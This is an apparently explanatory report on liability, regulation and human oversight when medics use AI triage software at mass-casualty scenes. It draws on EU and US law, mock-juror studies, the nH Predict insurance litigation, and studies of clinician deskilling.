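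Under the directive, the family must prove that the program was defective, that the man suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, even when the developer made it for its own use. An ambulance service that wrote its own triage program could therefore be liable as its maker. Public funding might not protect the service. In *Veedfald* (2001), under the old rules, the Court of Justice refused to exempt from liability a Danish county whose hospital pharmacy had made a faulty fluid for a kidney transplant.

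A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A program that misses one internal bleed in 50 is not defective just because it missed this one, or because a better version came out later. The family would have a stronger case if they showed that it missed bleeding in patients who could talk far more often than its instructions indicated. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers that would help them. The court allowed every device in a group with an abnormally high failure rate to count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

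The maker holds most of the evidence. Once the family has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose what is relevant, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the program was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence
- the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm

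A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the death, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. If the family shows that the defect or the link is likely, the court must presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive's presumption about safety rules, a program without the controls in Article 14 of the AI Act could be presumed defective once the Act's high-risk duties apply. Until then, a breach of device law could have the same effect.

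A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the medic also made a mistake, the maker still owes the family the full amount, although national law may let it recover some of the money from her employer. The family has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, so a service that deletes them at that point could lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

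### When decision support escapes FDA review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its clearance or approval before sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that an exempt program must meet:

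1. It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment or makes recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

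RoboScout's cameras, which measure a pulse from a casualty's face, would fail the first condition. A program for police officers would fail the third unless the officers were licensed or certified to provide care.

The fourth condition is the hardest for any triage program to meet. The FDA argues that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when time is short. One of its examples is a program that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major centre. The program doesn't analyse images, but the FDA still considers it a device because the decision is urgent.

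The evidence on automation bias is weaker than the guidance suggests. The FDA cites a single paper from 2004, and the trauma clinicians in Mastrianni's experiment mostly ignored the machine's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The argument about time doesn't depend on that evidence, because a medic with 30 seconds can't review how a model reached its answer, whether or not she follows it.

Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains that the FDA's 2022 guidance already excluded time-critical software from the exemption. The 2026 version moved that exclusion from the third condition to the fourth. It also relaxed the third condition, so the FDA won't enforce device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Software for urgent triage doesn't benefit from this change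 because it still fails the fourth condition.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". Officials partly clarified the term at a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They said that neither use in acute care nor a prediction about harm within 24 hours by itself makes a program a device. A program that helps a ward plan tomorrow's care might therefore escape regulation, but one that suggests triage tags at a crash scene almost certainly would not.

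### Malpractice and the standard of care

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. In the United States, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the harm. The standard is what a competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances, and European countries mostly use a similar test for fault. For the medic, those circumstances include the dark, the noise and the 30 seconds. If the program made an error, the family would still have to show that a competent medic would have noticed it or would not have relied on the program.

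Her written protocol may protect her more than the program does. If the man passed START's checks, he would also have received a yellow tag under that protocol. Where a protocol leaves room for judgment, as SALT does on whether someone is likely to survive, courts in many American states accept that competent clinicians can differ. This is similar to scoring a decision by whether it falls within a set of acceptable ones.

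Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that under current law a doctor is safest from liability when giving standard care, whatever the machine recommends. A doctor who departs from standard care on a machine's wrong advice risks liability, but one who rejects correct advice and gives standard care usually doesn't, even if the patient would have done better with the machine's choice. This gives doctors a reason to use machines only to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes much of the benefit. That could change if consulting a program becomes part of standard care.

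### What mock jurors decided

Jurors may judge a doctor's liability differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. When the machine recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly reduce the liability they assigned.

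Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 56.3% | 65.2% |
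| The machine missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The same, and the machine is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The machine found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, and half of the machine's alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist who rejected correct advice fared 17 percentage points worse in the brain case and 14 points worse in the cancer case than with no machine. When the radiologist and the machine made the same mistake, the radiologist fared slightly better than with no machine, but the difference could be chance. Disclosing the machine's error rates made a clear difference in the brain bleed case, but the smaller changes in the lung cancer case could also be chance. Publishing these error rates might therefore protect a service's medics as well as inform its patients.

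These participants answered a question online, without a judge's instructions, opposing experts or other jurors. The radiologist also had far more time than a medic. Real verdicts are scarce. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found 51 court cases about physical injuries involving software, mostly older kinds.

If juries do behave this way, the law encourages overtriage. A medic who changes the program's red to yellow leaves a record that could be used against her in court if the patient dies. If she changes yellow to red, the casualty who loses a place in the ambulance as a result will rarely find out and would struggle to prove that the place would have been his.

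### Emergency immunity and crisis standards of care

Every US state has a "Good Samaritan" law that protects people who volunteer help in an emergency, but these laws generally don't cover paid crews on duty. Many states protect those crews separately. In California, emergency medical staff are liable for care at the scene only if they act in bad faith or with gross negligence, which means care that falls far below the ordinary standard. The same protection covers a public agency that employs them. Accepting a well-tested program's suggestion under pressure would rarely be gross negligence.

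The federal PREP Act of 2005 goes further. In a pandemic, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear emergency, the health secretary can protect people who make, supply or use listed products from almost all claims except those for wilful misconduct. The Act could conceivably cover a triage device used in a pandemic, but not one used at an ordinary coach crash.

"Crisis standards of care" are plans for disasters in which normal care is impossible. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, set out the idea in 2009. A state usually has to declare that the standards apply. Some states give immunity to clinicians who follow them, while others offer only guidance. A crash with 40 casualties would probably be over before anyone made a declaration. The medic would then depend on the ordinary test, which already takes account of what was possible at the time.

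In Europe, a medic's protection often depends on who has to pay damages. Where German states run rescue services as a public function, the family claims against the public body, which can recover money from the medic only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. American soldiers mostly can't sue their government over battlefield triage, because the Supreme Court's 1950 ruling in *Feres v. United States* bars claims for injuries arising from service, but the Geneva rule on treatment order still binds the medics.

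### A casualty tagged too low

The man's family would have to prove different things against each defendant:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Fault under national law, though a public employer may pay | Care below the standard, or gross negligence where immunity applies |
| Hospital or ambulance service | An employee's fault, or its own in choosing, testing or training | Much the same, but a public body may have immunity |
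| Maker | A defect that caused the death, with no need to prove fault | A defect or carelessness, under state law |

To win a claim against the medic, the family would need an expert to testify that a competent medic would have tagged the man red. Their claim would have support if he had grey skin or a racing pulse, but not if the bleed showed no outward sign. They may have a stronger claim against the service for its own conduct. They could show that it skipped local tests, gave too little training or ignored reports of earlier misses, and that it had months to fix these problems.

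A claim against the maker is harder in the United States than under the new EU rules. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In many states the family would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, or that the company gave inadequate warnings. A company can usually meet its duty to warn by warning clinicians instead of patients. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest review. Makers of devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing ones generally don't have that protection.

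Causation could defeat any of these claims. Suppose a red tag would have raised the man's chance of survival from 10% to 45%. Under the traditional American rule, the family gets nothing, because he would probably have died anyway. Massachusetts and some other states compensate for the lost chance, so the family could receive 35% of the full damages for his death. French law also compensates for a lost chance, but German law generally doesn't. After a gross error in treatment, though, German law requires the defendant to prove that the error did not cause the harm. In every system, the claim could also fail if no ambulance was free to take him, because a red tag would not have helped.

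If the program did detect the bleeding but ranked the man low because the service had chosen to save as many people as possible, then it worked as intended. The family would have to challenge the service's policy instead. A court is unlikely to find a defensible policy negligent just because a different one would have saved him.

### Whether too much liability falls on clinicians

Critics of the present system argue that the medic is the easiest to blame, because a jury can understand what she did more easily than how engineers trained a model. Mello and Guha warn that software companies also use contracts to shift liability onto hospitals. It would be inconsistent for a court to blame the medic for not reviewing urgent advice, since the FDA treats such advice as a device partly because clinicians have no time to review it.

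The case for keeping some liability with clinicians is that they can see the patient. A medic with complete immunity would have no legal reason to check the machine's advice against the patient in front of her, and a service could treat her approval as a formality. The standard of care already takes her circumstances into account, and her employer or insurer usually pays any damages.

That last point is only partly reassuring, because a lawsuit can damage her career no matter who pays. Fear of being sued is also unlikely to prevent errors that she couldn't have detected.

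It makes sense to keep the medic liable for ignoring plain signs, such as a casualty who collapses in front of her, and to hold the service and the maker liable for hidden failures. The EU directive partly does this, since the family can claim against the maker without proving that anyone was careless. American immunity laws protect the medic but can leave the family with nobody to claim from, if the protection extends to her employer and the court decides that software is not a product. A state that shields its medics should therefore make sure the family can still get compensation from the service, the maker or a public fund.

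## Procedures that keep decisions answerable to people

A medic's power to refuse a machine's advice protects patients only if she can use that power, and many governments assume she can. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents on human oversight of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some rely on a person's discretion to overrule the machine, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

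Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get round a limit on fully automated decisions by having someone sign them. People who are free to overrule an algorithm often make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. None of the policies defines "meaningful". They tend to require reviewers to understand the algorithm and consider other evidence, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias can persist after training.

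Green also argues that these rules make bad algorithms look safe. Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but answers critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff review. If the algorithm fails, the staff are in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

His evidence doesn't prove that people are unable to oversee algorithms. He cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In three of the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who kept their own answer when the machine disagreed were right more often than wrong. Whether people can oversee an algorithm depends on the task and the conditions, so a service has to test it.

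Some failures are invisible to any single reviewer. In June 2026 Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* that oversight by clinicians is more "symbolic reassurance" than protection. Their summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), cites lack of time and harms to particular groups among its reasons. A doctor using SOFA scores in 2020 could have checked every score at the bedside without discovering that the scores overestimated Black patients' risk of death. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price also thinks that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians checking each recommendation.

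### nH Predict and the 1% target

An American insurance dispute shows how an employer can weaken a reviewer's freedom to disagree. naviHealth, which has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth Group since 2020, manages nursing-home stays after hospital care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with similar people in a database of six million.

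Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022 their patients' stays had to be within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, and in 2023 within 1%. If the algorithm estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed no more than 101. Case managers assembled the records and either pressed for more care or recommended a denial, and one of the company's physicians made the final decision.

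Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for late paperwork and for missing goals, including this target. A training document told staff that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should cite the algorithm's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to refuse care. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that care coordinators may approve care but not deny it. Coordinators do use the tool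 to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay.

Both accounts could be largely true. A physician might judge each file independently, but someone with a target to meet assembled the file and recommended an answer, and the algorithm influenced when the question came up. A rule about who signs the denial does not change those earlier steps.

The courts have not decided who is right. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, and their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company deliberately used the targets to limit employees' discretion. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025 but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about whether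 it designed the tool to supplant physicians' decisions, and about how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators. The order leaves for later whether the tool determines coverage. Through the summer of 2026 the case moved towards a decision on whether it can cover everyone affected, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

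The newsletter also traces the often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict to the lawsuit, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be read as the error rate for all denials.

### Before an event

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

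This suits mass-casualty triage, where nobody has time to deliberate once the casualties are on the ground. A named body, such as a board with clinicians, managers and residents of the area, could publish a short document that settles:

- the priorities, including any weight on saving the most lives against helping the worst injured
- the casualties and conditions for which the program may give advice (not children, for instance, if nobody has tested it on children)
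- the test results for medics with and without the program, and how often they caught its errors
- who may suspend the program, and what would require them to

Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend a harmful system. This would give residents more influence than a consultation does, although a community board would still need clinicians' help to recognise some of the harms.

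A board can also be a formality. UnitedHealth has an internal AI Review Board, but the families needed a court order to get the board's records on nH Predict and the names of its members. Public approval also takes time, and if the program works, casualties may die while the board debates it. A service can shorten the delay by running the program silently in the meantime.

### During an event

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists powers that an overseer must have, but an overseer may still be unable to use them. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues that names four things an overseer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. A service can supply knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene through training, policy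 and a well-designed screen, but time is much harder to supply when a medic has 30 seconds for each casualty.

One answer is to divide the work. The medic can change any tag with one tap and doesn't have to give a reason. A triage officer, whose name goes on the record when the incident begins, watches the scene as a whole and can switch off the advice for everybody. The medic calls the officer in cases agreed beforehand, such as when:

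- she and the program differ by two categories, for example red against green
- the program suggests "expectant" for someone who is breathing
- the casualty belongs to a group the board excluded
- the advice contradicts something obvious, as when the program tags a walking man black

Each call takes time, so drills should show how many calls medics make. If they call the officer about 12 of 40 casualties and each call takes a minute, the officer will spend 12 minutes answering, which is too long if people are bleeding. In that case the board should drop some triggers or conclude that the program isn't ready.

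The medic may also have no officer with her. At the Manchester Arena, Patrick Ennis was for a time the only paramedic in the foyer where the bomb had exploded. Abulibdeh and colleagues think that relying on constant human availability in poorer countries is unrealistic and may even add to the risk. The board therefore needs a default for unsupervised scenes. It might let the program show vital signs but hold back its ranking until a second person arrives. If tests show that a lone medic does better with the ranking, the program should show it without waiting.

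### A log entry from the coach crash

For the man with internal bleeding whom the medic at the coach crash tagged yellow, a useful log entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry | How it is captured |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty and medic | No. 14; medic's staff number | Automatic |
| Times | Reached 14:31:44; advice shown 14:32:06; tagged 14:32:14 | Automatic |
| Scene | 11 people untagged; 2 ambulances free | Automatic |
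| Program's data | Pulse 104; breathing 22; obeys commands; no blood pressure | Automatic |
| Program's estimate | 6% chance of needing surgery within the hour | Automatic |
| Service's rule | Red at 10% or above (policy version 3) | Automatic |
| Medic's first choice | Red | One tap before the advice |
| Final tag | Yellow | One tap |
| Reason | "Pale but talking. Going with yellow." | Three-second voice note |
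| Added at 17:50 | "His skin was grey. I put it down to the cold." | Interview |

The entry records the program's estimate separately from the service's rule. If the threshold had been 5%, the same estimate would have put the man in the red category, so his family can ask the service to justify setting it at 10%. One death can't show that the estimate was wrong. To check the program's calibration, reviewers would have to look up everyone it rated near 6% and count how many needed surgery.

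A reader needs the times and the state of the scene to judge the medic fairly. With only the advice and the final tag, the reader would see just that she gave up a correct answer. The full entry also shows that she had eight seconds after the advice appeared and that 11 people were still waiting.

Much of the decision still can't be recorded. The responder may have noticed the man's skin without putting it into words, and she had no time to list what she considered and rejected. Even a three-second note for each of 40 casualties would take two minutes, so the service might ask for one only when she and the program disagree. A helmet camera could show that the man was pale but not whether she noticed, and it would film people in distress. The log also has no entry for casualties whom nobody reached.

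The interview fills some gaps, but less reliably. By evening she may know that he died, and Baron and Hershey's work on outcome bias suggests that knowing this will affect how she and everyone else judge the choice. The service should interview her before she learns the outcome if it can, and should never merge later additions with what she recorded at the scene.

### Review and complaints

Reviewing cases one at a time would miss most patterns. Suppose that over two years the program gave yellow tags to nine casualties who could talk but were bleeding internally, and that medics had first chosen red for six of them. The board could then change the rule so that, for casualties with grey skin, the program may raise a medic's tag but not lower it. It would also have to check how many people without serious injuries would get red tags under the new rule. Publishing the change with its reasons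 would satisfy Daniels and Sabin's condition that those in charge revise decisions in light of new evidence.

Complaints bring in cases that reviewers might not choose, but they are a poor substitute for review. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to admit patients to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal, and 82 went unchallenged. (UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests by then, so these figures are not evidence about the tool.)

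Triage would probably produce even fewer complaints, because some of the people with the most reason to complain will have died or been unconscious, and their families may not know that a program was involved. The service should tell the families, give them the log entry in plain language, and name someone outside the triage team who can reopen the case. Even if nobody complains, it should also review a random sample of all tags and every death among people tagged yellow or green.

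### Testing whether the oversight is real

A team can adopt all of these procedures without changing any of its decisions. The most direct test is to plant errors in a drill and count how many of them people catch. Suppose that 20 of the program's 100 tags are wrong and the medics refuse 12 of those 20, or 60%. The testers also need to count refusals of the 80 correct tags, because medics who refused 60% of all tags at random would catch about as many errors. If the medics refused only eight of the correct tags, or 10%, they can tell good advice from bad. One drill is not enough, however, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

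The planted errors should be ones that a medic could detect. A hidden bleed with no outward sign tests the program, not her.

The rate at which people overrule the machine in ordinary use is easy to count, but it is a bad target. Green notes that some official guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automatic. But if a program gives correct advice on 95 of 100 casualties and a medic overrules it on 20, she rejects correct advice at least 15 times.

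The time spent on each decision can show that human review is a formality. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second, which is too fast to read a medical file. The naviHealth case manager who spoke to Ross and Herman had 27 patients, and had recently had 40. In a 40-hour week, 40 patients get an average of an hour each, including phone calls, meetings and paperwork. Triage decisions are normally quick, so their time should be compared with how long the required checks take. If feeling for a pulse and counting breaths takes 15 seconds and medics usually accept a tag after four seconds, they are probably skipping the checks. A longer time doesn't prove that they are thinking, since the screen may be slow.

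Testers should also find out what extra work and risk people take on when they refuse a tool's advice. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where an AI tool flags likely cancer. Agreeing with the tool could lead to unnecessary and perhaps harmful care. If the doctor overrules it, they must document and justify not doing a biopsy, and they could be blamed if the tool was right. A service can compare the screen taps, paperwork, performance ratings and discipline that follow when staff accept advice and when they refuse it. Reasons for refusals are useful, but asking only those who refuse to explain their decision makes agreeing easier. The service could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

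The last test is to give an outsider ten past decisions, chosen at random, and ask them what the machine advised, what the person knew, which rule applied and who could have stopped the decision. The outsider doesn't necessarily need the source code, which the Minnesota court did not make UnitedHealth disclose. But the service should keep each old version of the program working so that somebody can rerun it on the same data.

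Without records, an assurance of human review is hard to check. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes an AI pilot that has been reviewing whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments in six American states since January 2026. The agency in charge says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency in March, alleging that it had failed to answer a request for records about the pilot's design, safeguards and performance.

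### Whether people can still decide unaided

A medic who can no longer triage without the program can't tell when it is wrong or take over when it fails. Most evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so a change in the season or in who came for examination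 could account for some or all of the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than counting those in which they found an adenoma.

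| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule one out. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall at the Polish centres. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart, so skill gained through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial took the AI away, while the Polish centres had brought it into routine use, and doctors may behave differently when they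 expect to have it back for the next patient.

Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The retrospective study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

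Triage differs from colonoscopy because medics rarely do it for real and get most of their skill from drills. If every drill uses the program, new medics may never learn to triage without it. A service should therefore run some drills with the program switched off. It should also record medics' unaided accuracy before introducing the program, as a baseline.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for disaster exercises, a service would need about 780 tags before and 780 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate decline, from 80% correct to 74%. Each set would take roughly 20 medics tagging 40 casualties apiece, and more in practice, because one medic's tags tend to resemble each other. Written cases would make it affordable to run this test every year, although they can't show whether a medic notices grey skin.
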